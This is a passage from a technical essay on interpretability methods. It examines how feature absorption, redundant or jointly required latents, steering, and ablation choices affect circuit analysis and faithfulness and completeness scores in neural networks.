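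These effects are best measured close to the intervention. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the original and replacement models and compared the results. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. If a prediction fails ten layers downstream, the error may have arisen at any layer in between.

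Training a second transcoder from a different random start is a useful but incomplete check. When Shabalin and Piotrowski did this with a million latents, only about 22,000 had close matches in the other run. Latents without a match are suspect, but some matched latents may not be real either. The latent for Olah's repeated point would probably return in every run, because the data and the penalty favour it. A better check would be to remove most examples of "short" from the transcoder's training data. If the "short" latent disappears and the general latents still reproduce the MLP's output on that word, the dictionary probably added the path.

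Researchers can also look for the path in the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues repeated one of the cross-layer transcoder case studies using neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and got similar results. Such agreement is fairly strong evidence that the path exists in the original model, because the neuron graph does not depend on dictionary training. Failing to find the path is weaker evidence that it is absent, because many neurons may each carry a small part of it.

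Ablating a suspicious latent alone can be misleading. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 87 transcoder latents that write to the part of the activation used for addition. Removing the contributions of the 63 that closely resemble neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so the researchers consider them artefacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%. The 24 latents evidently write something that matters once the others are gone, even if the model doesn't compute it the way these latents do.

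## What ablating one or both overlapping features shows

In the addition experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, ablating both groups of latents together did far more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each group alone. In other cases, the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The difference depends on how the model combines the latents' outputs, so researchers need to ablate both latents together as well as each one alone to measure how much an overlapping pair matters.

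### Three ways to combine two contributions

Suppose the general latent contributes x to some output, the subcase latent contributes y, and both contributions equal 1 on "short". The output could be the sum, x + y. It could be a backup response, min(1, x + y), where either contribution alone gives the full output. Or it could be a joint requirement, max(0, x + y − 1), where neither contribution produces any output alone. The effect of an ablation is the drop in output.

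| Response | Output on "short" | Effect of ablating the general latent | Effect of ablating the subcase latent | Effect of ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Joint requirement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When one latent can compensate for the loss of the other, ablating either one alone leaves the output unchanged. Neither latent then seems to matter, although the output depends entirely on the two of them. When the output requires both latents, ablating either one removes all of it, so adding the two separate effects gives twice the actual output.

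A transcoder latent with a threshold of 1 computes max(0, x + y − 1) exactly. Subtracting this output from x + y gives min(1, x + y), so a model can also build a backup response from simple parts.

Ablating latents in a chain can have the same effects as ablating latents that are jointly required. If an early "short" latent activates a later general latent, and only the general latent drives the output, then ablating either one reduces the output to zero. To distinguish a chain from a joint requirement, a researcher can ablate "short" and restore the general latent to its usual value. The output returns if the latents form a chain, but stays at zero if both are required.

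Researchers use the word "redundancy" for both non-additive patterns. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses it for causes that are each sufficient, which is the backup response. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, uses it when a joint ablation has a smaller effect than the sum of the separate effects. In the table, that happens only under the joint requirement.

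The synergy score from Chen and colleagues' pruning work also causes confusion, because it measures what latents restore, not what removing them destroys. Two latents that back each other up score 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, but the same formula applied to their ablation effects gives 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. A claim that two latents are redundant therefore means little unless the joint effect and both individual effects are given.

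### Logits, probabilities and accuracy

The apparent effect of an ablation also depends on how the researcher measures the output. Suppose S competes with one other letter, and the general and subcase latents each add 4 to S's logit. Without either latent, S trails by 2. With one it leads by 2, and with both it leads by 6.

Each single ablation has an effect of 4 logits and the joint ablation has an effect of 8, so the effects are exactly additive. But the probability of S is 99.8% with both latents, 88% with one and 12% with neither. Each single ablation lowers the probability by about 12 percentage points and the joint ablation lowers it by about 88, which looks very much like a backup response.

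If S instead trails by 6 without the latents, it trails by 2 with one latent and leads by 2 with both. Each single ablation then lowers the probability of S by 76 points and the joint ablation lowers it by 88, so it looks as if both latents were required. Each latent adds 4 to S's margin in both examples, and only the starting margin differs.

Accuracy exaggerates this further, since an answer counts as correct until another scores higher. In the first example S remains the top answer after either single ablation, while in the second either one is enough to displace it. The addition experiment measured accuracy, so its large joint effect could come partly from additive effects that together eliminated the correct answer's lead. Comparing the effects in logits would be a sensible first check.

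### Causes that single ablations miss

Mueller traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, which most ablation studies assume. Under this theory, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without the cause.

Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If we take away only one rock, the bottle still breaks, so the test implies that neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it has the same structure as the backup response.

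In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw. Similarly, when researchers ablate certain attention heads in a language model, backup heads that had been contributing little take over their function.

Mueller says that ordinary ablations reveal the active component in such cases and miss only the backup. That seems right when the backup compensates for only part of the active component's effect. If it compensates fully, the output doesn't change and the ablation reveals neither component, although a researcher could still find the active one by its effect on nodes that the backup doesn't reach.

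Ablating every combination of latents quickly becomes impractical, since a hundred active latents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Mueller therefore suggests a greedy search that adds one component to the ablated set at a time. For preemption, it may be enough to ablate the components already found and see which others now affect the output. A greedy search can still miss a pure backup pair, because ablating either latent alone has no effect. Pairs of general and subcase latents are easier to find than most, since researchers can use their labels to choose which pairs to ablate.

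Another suggestion is to ablate a component where it is active and also inject it where it is inactive. On a prompt where both latents are off, injecting one at strength 1 produces an output of 1 under the additive and backup responses, and 0 under the joint requirement. So injection reveals backups that ablation misses, but only ablation reveals joint requirements. Some circuit-search methods use this difference to sort components into logic gates.

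Mueller also recommends varying the data and output measures, because two components that look interchangeable on geography questions may have different effects elsewhere, and single ablations could then find each of them. Since nobody knows the true causes in a large model, Mueller proposes developing search methods on toy models built to include overdetermination and preemption.

It is unclear how common pure overdetermination is. Mueller acknowledges that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has some measurable effect alone. But even if a tractable search misses only a few causes, Mueller argues that the omissions could be systematic, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Thresholds make this worse by removing latents with small but real effects from the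 circuit.

Ablating features together at least shows whether the group matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on latents in Gemma 2 2B. In one task, the model had to spot trigger words and output the label the prompt had assigned to them. Ablating nine latents together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine similarly active random latents left it at 93.6% on average. The researchers note that this doesn't show that every latent in the group is necessary. All nine could contribute a little, or a few could account for the whole drop.

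### Ablating a latent that has absorbed the general direction

The three responses assume that each latent contributes only its own concept. Under absorption, the "short" latent writes the direction g for "starts with S" along with the direction w for the word. As Hoang and colleagues write it out, ablating a latent subtracts

z · d

from the activation, where z is the latent's activation and d is its whole decoder direction. Ablating an absorbing "short" latent therefore removes the letter as well as the word. If "say S" reads g with weight 2 and w with weight 1, the ablation lowers its input by 3, of which the word contributed only 1. The measured effect is correct for the latent but overstates the effect of its concept by a factor of three.

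If the target reads only g, the error is total. This is why Chanin and colleagues' projection control on "short", which left the letter component in place, was so informative.

The same shift can make the response hard to identify. In the next table, g and w each contribute 1 on "short", as in the first example. The dictionary absorbs none, half or all of g into the subcase latent. Each cell lists the effects of ablating the general latent, the subcase latent and both together.

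| Response | Clean coding | Half absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1, 1, 2 | 0.5, 1.5, 2 | 0, 2, 2 |
| Backup | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Joint requirement | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

Ablating both latents has the same effect across each row, because together they always write g + w. This makes the joint effect the most trustworthy of the three numbers, though it doesn't separate the letter's contribution from the word's.

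Under full absorption, ablation gives the same results whether the model needs both the letter and the word or could manage with either. In both cases, the subcase latent appears to be the only cause. More ablations of the two latents can't distinguish these cases, because the dictionary has combined g and w into one latent. A researcher would have to remove the two directions separately.

Under full absorption, ablating "short" removes both g and w. The general latent doesn't turn on at that layer, because the encoder reads the activation before the ablation. The general latent is therefore not a backup, although the way it stays off while "short" fires looks a little like preemption.

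Replacing latents with their average activation instead of zero creates another problem. Suppose the general latent fires at strength 1 on 10% of tokens, so its average is 0.1. Under full absorption, it doesn't fire on "short", so setting it to 0.1 adds more g to an activation that already contains the full amount. The supposed ablation then pushes the model slightly towards S.

An ablation's effect on one prompt may also be a poor predictor of its effect on others. Hoang and colleagues ablated latents separately on up to 64 prompts each and compared the resulting changes in the logits. The latents came from a test about which country a city is in, where one might expect fairly stable effects. Of 10,632 latents with enough data, across three types of SAE, only 25 met the criterion for changing the logits in a consistent direction.

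The decoder direction is the same for every prompt, so the variation must arise in later layers. The same pair of latents could therefore act as backups in one sentence and have additive effects in another.

### Joint ablations in a single-cell model

Kendiukhov ablated related latents together in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity measurements from about 100 million single cells. Its SAE latents have labels such as "mitosis" or "vesicle transport", which come from comparing the genes they represent with databases of biological pathways. Two latents can share a pathway without one's concept being a subcase of the other's, so the results are only indirect evidence about pairs like "starts with S" and "short".

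For three latents A, B and C, the redundancy ratio is

R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|),

where each d is the effect of an ablation on a later latent, in standard deviations. A ratio of 1 means that the effects add up. For 20 pairs of latents from the same pathway, the median was 0.74.

Kendiukhov takes the pair result from a companion study and gives the formula only for triplets. The March 2026 version of that study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), describes only single ablations and lists pairs as unexplored. The pair result is still plausible, because the pairs within the later paper's triplets have average ratios between 0.72 and 0.78.

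The triplet experiment covered eight groups of three latents, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11. Kendiukhov ran all seven possible ablations on 200 cells and measured latents in layer 17. The ratio averaged 0.59 for the seven same-pathway triplets. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 4,703 of 5,000 cases and larger in 7, where each case pairs a triplet with a later latent that it affected.

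Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and has no logic gates that need several features at once. The first table supports nearly the opposite conclusion. A joint requirement gives a ratio of 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for triplets. A backup pair gives 1 divided by 0, and a weaker backup gives a ratio above 1. The results are evidence against backups but are compatible with joint requirements.

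These results are also compatible with a chain in which a mitosis latent in layer 0 feeds one in layer 5, which feeds another in layer 11. Ablating any of them would interrupt the same path, and a pure chain of three also has a ratio of 1/3.

The paper defines an interaction term as well:

I = d_ABC − d_AB − d_AC − d_BC + d_A + d_B + d_C.

For three latents, the interaction term I can't distinguish a case where any one latent is sufficient from a case where all three are necessary. I is the effect of ablating all three, minus the summed effects of ablating each pair, plus the summed effects of ablating each latent alone. If any one latent is sufficient, only the triple ablation has an effect, so I = 1. If all three are necessary, every ablation has an effect of 1, so I = 1 − 3 + 3 = 1. The single-ablation effects are more informative because they are 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

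A more basic problem is that the ratio might be below 1 even if the effects simply add up, because the companion paper divides the average change in a latent by a standard deviation. If that is the standard deviation of the changes from cell to cell, the effects of joint ablations look smaller than they are. Together, two independent effects of equal size have twice the average change of one but √2 times the standard deviation, so the standardised effect grows only by √2 and the ratio is √2/2, or 0.71. For three effects it is √3/3, or 0.58.

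These values are very close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. The papers don't describe the calculation precisely enough to confirm this explanation, and a standard deviation based on the latents' ordinary activity would not create the same problem. Repeating the analysis with unstandardised changes would show whether the explanation is correct.

The one triplet that mixed two pathways, DNA damage response and mitosis, also gives reason to doubt that shared meaning lowered the ratio. If it did, this triplet should have had a higher ratio, but its ratio was 0.56. However, the two pathways are biologically related, and a single triplet is weak evidence.

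Ablating a third latent added little once the first two were ablated, with medians between 0.006 and 0.184 across triplets. The third latent's contribution may overlap with those of the other two, but the result would be the same if it had little effect on its own.

The words "necessary" and "redundant" can easily mislead when comparing the two papers. In the companion study, 80.1% of the significant effects in the main Geneformer experiment were reductions in a later latent's activity, from which Kendiukhov infers that latents hold necessary rather than redundant information. The later paper calls the same model's circuits massively redundant. Both descriptions can be true if ablating each latent alone has an effect and those effects overlap. The companion study also ablated latents only one at a time and kept only effects above half a standard deviation, so it would have missed a latent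 whose role a backup could fill.

### Steering as an alternative to ablation

Researchers can add to a latent's contribution instead of removing it. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, chose this approach to study how Gemma 3 4B represents its default assistant and the characters it plays. They argue that ablating one latent understates its role because other latents may continue to supply the feature if the dictionary splits it, and because the model can recover information present at several tokens from one where the researcher hasn't intervened.

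They therefore changed the activation x at every token to

x + α · m · d,

where d is the latent's decoder direction, m is its highest activation in their data, and α is 2 or −2. A language model judged how the output changed, and the researchers checked its judgments. Because this adds a signal, the other pieces of a split feature can't hide the result.

The argument is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. Danilov and colleagues say, without giving figures, that in a preliminary check, ablating one latent rarely changed a behaviour they knew it was tied to.

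Neither ablating nor steering a single latent measures a feature's whole contribution when several latents share it. Suppose five latents each supply 0.2 of a feature's total contribution of 1. Ablating one removes only its own 0.2. Steering the same latent at twice its usual strength adds 0.4, which may be enough to change the output visibly, but that amount depends on the strength the researcher chose.

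Strong steering can even make one latent produce an effect that normally requires two. Without its partner, a latent at strength 1 produces max(0, 1 − 1) = 0, but at strength 2 it produces max(0, 2 − 1) = 1. The latent then looks sufficient on its own, although it never has this effect alone in ordinary text. Negative steering has a related problem because it can push the activation below zero, whereas an ordinary ablation stops at zero.

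In a control experiment, Danilov and colleagues found that steering with a random direction often has some consistent effect. They tested 50 random directions at each of layers 9, 17 and 22, with strengths typical of real latents. A direction passed if it produced the same kind of change in at least 10 of 12 outputs for at least two of six combinations of prompt type and steering sign. The pass rates at the three layers were 72%, 60% and 40%, respectively.

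However, random directions mostly had vague effects. Between 69% and 85% of those that passed had no distinct effect across most of the combinations, compared with 21% to 26% of the real latents. None of the random directions made a character start behaving like the assistant, as some real latents did. The specific content of a steering effect is therefore much stronger evidence than its existence.

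For an absorbing latent, even a specific effect can be misleading. Steering with "short" adds g + w, so the model may become more likely to answer S on a prompt unrelated to the word. A researcher could easily conclude that the concept "short" promotes S. With the earlier weights, each unit of steering raises "say S" by 3 under full absorption and by 1 under clean coding. If the target reads only g, the whole effect comes from the absorbed letter.

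The general latent is a better candidate for steering. In the toy models of absorption, its decoder still writes exactly the general direction g, even though its encoder doesn't activate on "short". Steering with the latent can therefore reveal an effect on "short" that ablation can't, since ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. Such an effect shows that the model responds to g on that word, but not which latent supplied g in the unmodified run. Finding that out still requires ablating the letter and word components of "short" separately.

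### Repeating an ablation with another dictionary

If an ablation reveals something about the model, a second dictionary trained on the same layer should contain one or more latents whose removal has the same effect. Li (2026) tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors.

In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. Li took 128 latents from each one and paired them with their closest matches in the other four, which gives 2,560 pairs. The matching uses decoder directions and gives each latent exactly one partner. Li then ablated the two latents of a pair separately and compared the changes in the network's output:

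error = Σ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ‖first change‖²,

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, meaning that the difference between the changes is at most half the size of the first.

The pass rates were 12%, 41% and 70%. When Li shuffled the matches, no pair passed, so the successes aren't due to chance. But even in the best setting, the closest match to a latent failed to reproduce the effect of ablating that latent 30% of the time. An effect measured with a single dictionary may therefore be specific to that dictionary, even if another dictionary has a latent that looks like a match.

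The failures could occur because the second dictionary splits one latent into several. Li tested this by building replacements from more than one latent. In one method, Li added latents one at a time, up to eight, each time choosing the one that most improved the match at the edited layer. In another, Li fitted a weighted sum of all the latents in the second dictionary.

| Setting | Best single match | Up to eight latents | Weighted sum of all latents |
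|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 | 304 | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 | 1,058 | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-width SAE | 1,790 | 1,795 | 1,852 |

The replacements hardly helped. If a latent had simply split, its pieces would add up to the original, so splitting probably explains few of the failures. Absorption is harder to rule out because a fixed sum of latents can't undo it.

Suppose the first dictionary's "short" latent writes g + w, while the second dictionary has clean coding, with a general latent that writes g and a "short" latent that writes w. Suppose also that g and w are orthogonal and equally long. Ablating the clean "short" latent removes only w, so it misses half of the squared change and the error at the edited layer is 0.50. Adding the general latent to the replacement removes g on "short" as needed, but also removes it from every other S-word. If "short"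 makes up 5% of S-words, the best weighted sum of the two latents lowers the error only to 0.475, and the pair still fails.

A general latent can instead pass too easily. Suppose it covers all S-words in one dictionary but misses "short" in the other. If "short" again makes up 5% of the cases, the error at the layer is only 0.05.

Li's experiment didn't measure absorption, and the results may differ in language models. But the comparison at the edited layer takes little compute, and in Li's data it correctly predicted the outcome of the full test for about 99% of pairs. A version for language models could calculate this error separately for each word. In the last example, the error averages 0.05 but is 1 on "short", where ablating the second general latent removes nothing.

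## What faithfulness and completeness scores miss

Since ablating every combination of nodes is impractical, researchers usually test a circuit as a whole by ablating everything outside it and measuring how well the model still performs. A circuit can pass this test perfectly while leaving out one of two overlapping features.

### One score for the circuit and one for the rest

Marks and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

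F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m(M) is the performance of the whole model, such as its average preference for the right verb over the wrong one. m(C) is its performance when every node outside the circuit takes its average activation, and m(∅) is its performance when every node in the model takes its average activation. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model.

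The completeness test applies the same formula to the complement, M \ C, which is everything outside the circuit. The ideal score is 0, because the rest of the model should then be unable to do the task. (A low completeness score is therefore good.)

Suppose the general latent and the "short" latent both fire cleanly on "short" and contribute 1 each, and the circuit contains only the general latent. With ablated latents set to zero, the scores depend on how the model combines the two contributions:

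| Response | Faithfulness of the circuit (general latent) | Faithfulness of the complement (subcase latent) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | ½ | ½ |
| Backup | 1 | 1 |
| Joint requirement | 0 | 0 |

In the backup case, one researcher could report the general latent as the circuit and conclude that the model applies a rule about first letters. Another could report the "short" latent and conclude that the model has memorised how the word is spelled. Both circuits score 1 on faithfulness. Their complements also score 1, so the completeness test shows that both circuits are missing something.

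Completeness can mislead in the opposite direction. Under a joint requirement, the complement of the general latent scores an ideal 0 even though the circuit lacks half the mechanism. Faithfulness and completeness are more informative together. They add up to 1 for the additive response, 2 for the backup and 0 for the joint requirement, although in a larger circuit backups and joint requirements could offset each other in the sum.

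Choosing the smallest faithful circuit doesn't solve the problem of redundant paths. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two nodes, A and B, copy an input X that is either 0 or 1, and the output is A OR B. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest leaves a tie between {A} and {B} and excludes the only circuit that contains both paths.

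Researchers can distinguish the tied circuits by comparing their predictions for interventions on single nodes. If X is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0, the model still outputs 1, but the circuit {A} predicts 0. Setting B to 0 rules out {B} in the same way.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) argues that many circuits may reach a given faithfulness, but that a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. This holds in the backup example, where only the circuit with both latents scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

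A different dictionary can still give a different answer. Under full absorption, the "short" latent also supplies the letter, so a circuit containing only that latent scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, even if later layers use only the letter. Both scores are perfect, but a reader who trusts the label will wrongly conclude that later layers use "short". No score based on ablating whole latents can detect this, because the circuit contains the right latent and the error is in its label.

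### How often several circuits fit

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) cites papers that refer to "the circuit" for a task without establishing that there is only one. It found that 4 of 56 candidate logic formulas could be mapped onto the same small network that computes XOR. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term strong circuit non-uniqueness for cases where two circuits are faithful within the same tolerance but share few edges.

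Different search methods also disagree about real models. Li and Subramani used two attribution methods to find circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for the same tasks. The two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical circuits. One method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Backups could cause the disagreement between methods, but so could a poor ranking by either method.

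Outranking random circuits doesn't show that a circuit includes every redundant path. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit ranked above all of its random sets. A circuit with only one of two redundant branches would probably pass this test, since few random sets would contain either branch.

### The subject-verb agreement circuits

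The best-known scores for circuits made of latents come from tests on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the model must choose a verb that agrees with "athlete". In an early version of their study, Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance on such tasks, while explaining half took about 1,500 neurons. The published version adds Gemma 2 2B, comparing about 500 feature nodes with 50,000 neurons.

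The comparison with neurons is now mostly outdated. On the same benchmark, Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness in Llama 3.1 8B with about 200 neurons. They used the activations inside the MLP instead of its outputs, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method. Much of the original gap therefore came from how researchers measured neurons.

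Node counts are also a poor guide to overlap, because absorption can replace two latents with one without making the model's mechanism any simpler.

Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including a node to keep the number of latents manageable for labelling. For agreement across a relative clause, the resulting circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma, both with a faithfulness of 0.21. The circuits may still show real steps in the computation, but on their own they recover only about a fifth of the performance.

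Adding one missing latent could raise the score a lot if the circuit can't work without it, while adding a missing backup might not raise it at all. So the missing nodes don't necessarily account for four fifths of the causes.

The completeness results are more informative about backups. Ablating only a few of the most important feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with every error node left in place. If other latents could have taken over completely, the performance would have survived. The complement therefore scores close to 0, and a small circuit also scores low. This pattern fits joint requirements or long chains better than full backups.

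Faithfulness and completeness scores don't measure how latents inside the circuit relate to each other. If a general latent and a latent for one of its subcases are both in the circuit, both tests keep or ablate them together, so the scores can't show whether one would have been enough.

The test also leaves out the first third of the circuit, because nodes there tend to respond to specific words and the test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuit. This is reasonable for studying grammar, but it excludes the layers where a latent for a single word is most likely to matter.

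### Why searches lose one branch of an OR gate

A circuit can also lack a backup because the search that produced it discarded one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies this using three logic gates, in which nodes A₁ and A₂ both feed a node B. The ADDER gate corresponds to the additive response, the OR gate to the backup response, and the AND gate to the joint-requirement response.

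Researchers can intervene in two ways. Noising starts from a normal prompt and replaces one activation with its value on a corrupted prompt, such as one where "Alice" replaces a repeated "John". Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores one activation to its normal value. In both cases, researchers keep the connection if the output changes noticeably.

| Gate | Does noising one input change the output? | Does denoising one input change the output? |
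|---|---|---|
| AND | yes | no |
| OR | no | yes |
| ADDER | yes | yes |

Noising therefore recovers complete AND and ADDER gates, and denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates. Most circuit searches use noising, and what they do with an OR gate depends on the algorithm:

- A greedy search such as ACDC tests the edges in order. It removes A₁, sees no change and leaves it out for good. Removing A₂ now does change the output, so A₂ stays. Reversing the order would have kept A₁.
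- A gradient method such as EAP estimates the effect of each edge with all the others in place, so it finds neither branch.
- EdgePruning learns a mask over all the edges while limiting their number. It keeps one branch to preserve the output and drops the other to save an edge, and the starting values of the mask determine which one survives.

Chen and colleagues confirmed this behaviour in a one-layer toy transformer with two attention heads. Each head outputs 1, and the next node computes ReLU(x − 1) for AND or 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for OR, where x is the sum of the heads' outputs.

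A minimal faithful circuit keeps exactly one branch of every OR gate. Suppose the output is (A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄), which equals 2 when all four inputs are on. The circuit {A₁, A₂, A₃} also outputs 2, so its faithfulness is 1. Adding A₄ would make the circuit larger without improving the score. But the complement, {A₄}, still outputs 1, so its faithfulness is ½ instead of 0.

A search for the smallest complete circuit drops an AND input instead, keeping {A₁, A₃, A₄}. Removing these three leaves only A₂, which outputs nothing by itself, so completeness is perfect. But the circuit outputs only 1, so its faithfulness is ½. Only the circuit with all four inputs scores perfectly on both.

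Chen and colleagues therefore run both interventions and compare the results. They label edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. The circuits found by the two interventions need to be about the same size, or many ADDER edges will appear in only one of them and get the wrong label.

A greedy search causes another labelling problem. It keeps one branch of an OR gate under noising and both under denoising, so the branch kept under noising appears in both circuits and is wrongly labelled ADDER. The labelling rule works better for gradient methods, because they miss both branches under noising.

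Chen and colleagues tested the labels by removing one or two edges into the same node in GPT-2 small, 30 times for each receiving node. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR edge had little effect, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. The labels therefore predict the effects of removing edges together reasonably well, at least on this task of completing a sentence with the right name.

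They also compared ordinary noising circuits with combined circuits on three tasks, at six sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuit damaged performance more than removing the noising circuit, as expected if the combined circuit contained more of the backups. The gap was largest for the gradient method, which had missed every OR branch.

Combined circuits also varied less between runs. For each method, the researchers produced 30 circuits from different random seeds and counted how many edges differed between pairs. The table shows how much adding denoising reduced the average difference on the name task.

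| Search method | Reduction with 1,000 edges | Reduction with 5,000 edges |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC (greedy) | 21.8 | 127 |
| EAP (gradient) | 4.7 | 14.5 |
| EdgePruning (learned mask) | 89.6 | 509.5 |

This fits the theory, since the gradient method doesn't choose a branch at random and had the least to gain. The EdgePruning figures are weaker evidence, because the combined version averages two separately trained masks, which would probably reduce the variation between runs even without OR gates.

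Combined circuits scored about the same on faithfulness as noising circuits, and denoising circuits scored lower. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show a practical advantage. The theory also predicts this result, because a faithfulness score does not rise when a circuit includes a second branch.

OR gates almost always took inputs from attention heads with the same function, while AND gates usually combined different functions. This makes OR gates a plausible model for a general latent and its subcase, which can also have similar functions. However, the study used attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so it isn't direct evidence about latents. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, so backups may matter more for explaining the model correctly than for reproducing its performance.

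### Replacement and completeness in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs have two scores of their own, which measure how much of the graph passes through latents instead of error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them clearly:

- The replacement score is the share of paths from the input tokens to the answer, weighted by strength, that pass only through latents.
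- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over nodes according to their influence on the answer.

Despite its name, this completeness score does not involve ablating a circuit, and here a high value is good. The replacement score is the probability that the backward random walk described earlier ends at a token rather than an error node.

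Suppose "say S" is the only input to the answer S. It receives 3 from the general and "short" latents combined and 1 from an error node, and both latents take input only from the token. Under clean coding, the general latent contributes 2 and the "short" latent contributes 1, while under full absorption the "short" latent contributes all 3. The error node contributes a quarter of the total in both cases, so the split between the latents doesn't affect the faithfulness or completeness score.

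That result depends on the setup, though. The table adds two variations, counting the answer itself as a node with influence 1.

| Example | Replacement: clean → absorbed | Completeness: clean → absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Both latents read only the token | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| Errors supply 40% of the general latent's input and 10% of the "short" latent's | 0.53 → 0.68 | 0.83 → 0.88 |
| "Say S" reads the word negatively, so the clean edges are +2 and −1 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.91 → 0.80 |

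In the second row, absorption improves both scores because it moves credit to the latent whose own inputs contain less error. In the third row, absorption replaces edges of +2 and −1 with a single edge of +1, so the same error edge makes up half of the input instead of a quarter. Absorption changes neither the model nor the error into "say S", so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better account of the overlapping pair.

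Some real double counting does lower the scores. In the earlier example with latent edges of 2 and 3 and an error edge of −2, the replacement score falls from 1 to 5/7, or about 0.71. But an unrelated error of +2 would cancel the −2 and bring the score back to 1.

Chains of overlapping latents lower the replacement score in particular, because each extra step is another point where a path can reach an error node. On one sample prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report completeness scores of 0.80 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37, respectively.

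The difference in path length could explain most of that gap. On the capital-analogy prompt, paths averaged 2.3 and 3.7 edges. If each step avoids error nodes with a probability equal to the completeness score, the expected replacement scores are 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40. This rough calculation suggests that a per-layer graph can score much worse even when its individual steps are nearly as well explained.

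Neither score involves an intervention, so neither can show whether one latent could replace another. Ameisen and colleagues warn against treating necessity as the only sign that a mechanism matters, because several mechanisms often contribute in parallel. They also chose not to score the simplified diagrams in their case studies, which leave out necessary but uninteresting parts. So a high score for the full graph doesn't apply to the few nodes that most readers see.

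### How the ablation method changes the score

Faithfulness also depends on what replaces the activations outside the circuit. Suppose that, under clean coding, the general latent and the "short" latent each add 1 on "short". The next table shows each latent's faithfulness as a one-node circuit when the other latent is replaced with zero or with its average over one of two datasets. In both datasets, "short" makes up a tenth of the S-words.

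| Replacement value | General latent alone | "Short" latent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average over words starting with all 26 letters equally | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Average over S-words only | 0 | 1 |

The general latent has an activation of 1 on every S-word, so replacing it with its average over S-words changes nothing. It therefore drops out of the circuit, and the whole effect is attributed to the "short" latent. Replacing the general latent's activation with its value from another prompt has the same result if that prompt contains "shirt", but not if it contains "table".

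These scores are all correct, but they measure different things. Zero ablation measures what produces the answer S at all, while averaging over S-words measures what distinguishes "short" from other words with the same first letter. A general feature is especially sensitive to the choice of ablation because it is more likely than its subcase to be present throughout the comparison set.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the same problem in a small transformer with a known algorithm. One connection carried only information about token positions, which doesn't change between prompts, so it belonged in the circuit under zero ablation but not when activations from other prompts replaced its own. Three search algorithms had seemed to miss the correct circuit, but all recovered it perfectly when the researchers defined it with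 the same type of ablation that the algorithms used.

A later paper retested a well-known GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences with the right name. The original study reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Ablating edges instead of whole nodes gave substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100% when the test distinguished between token positions. Ablating at every position gave lower scores, as did using activations from other prompts instead of averages.

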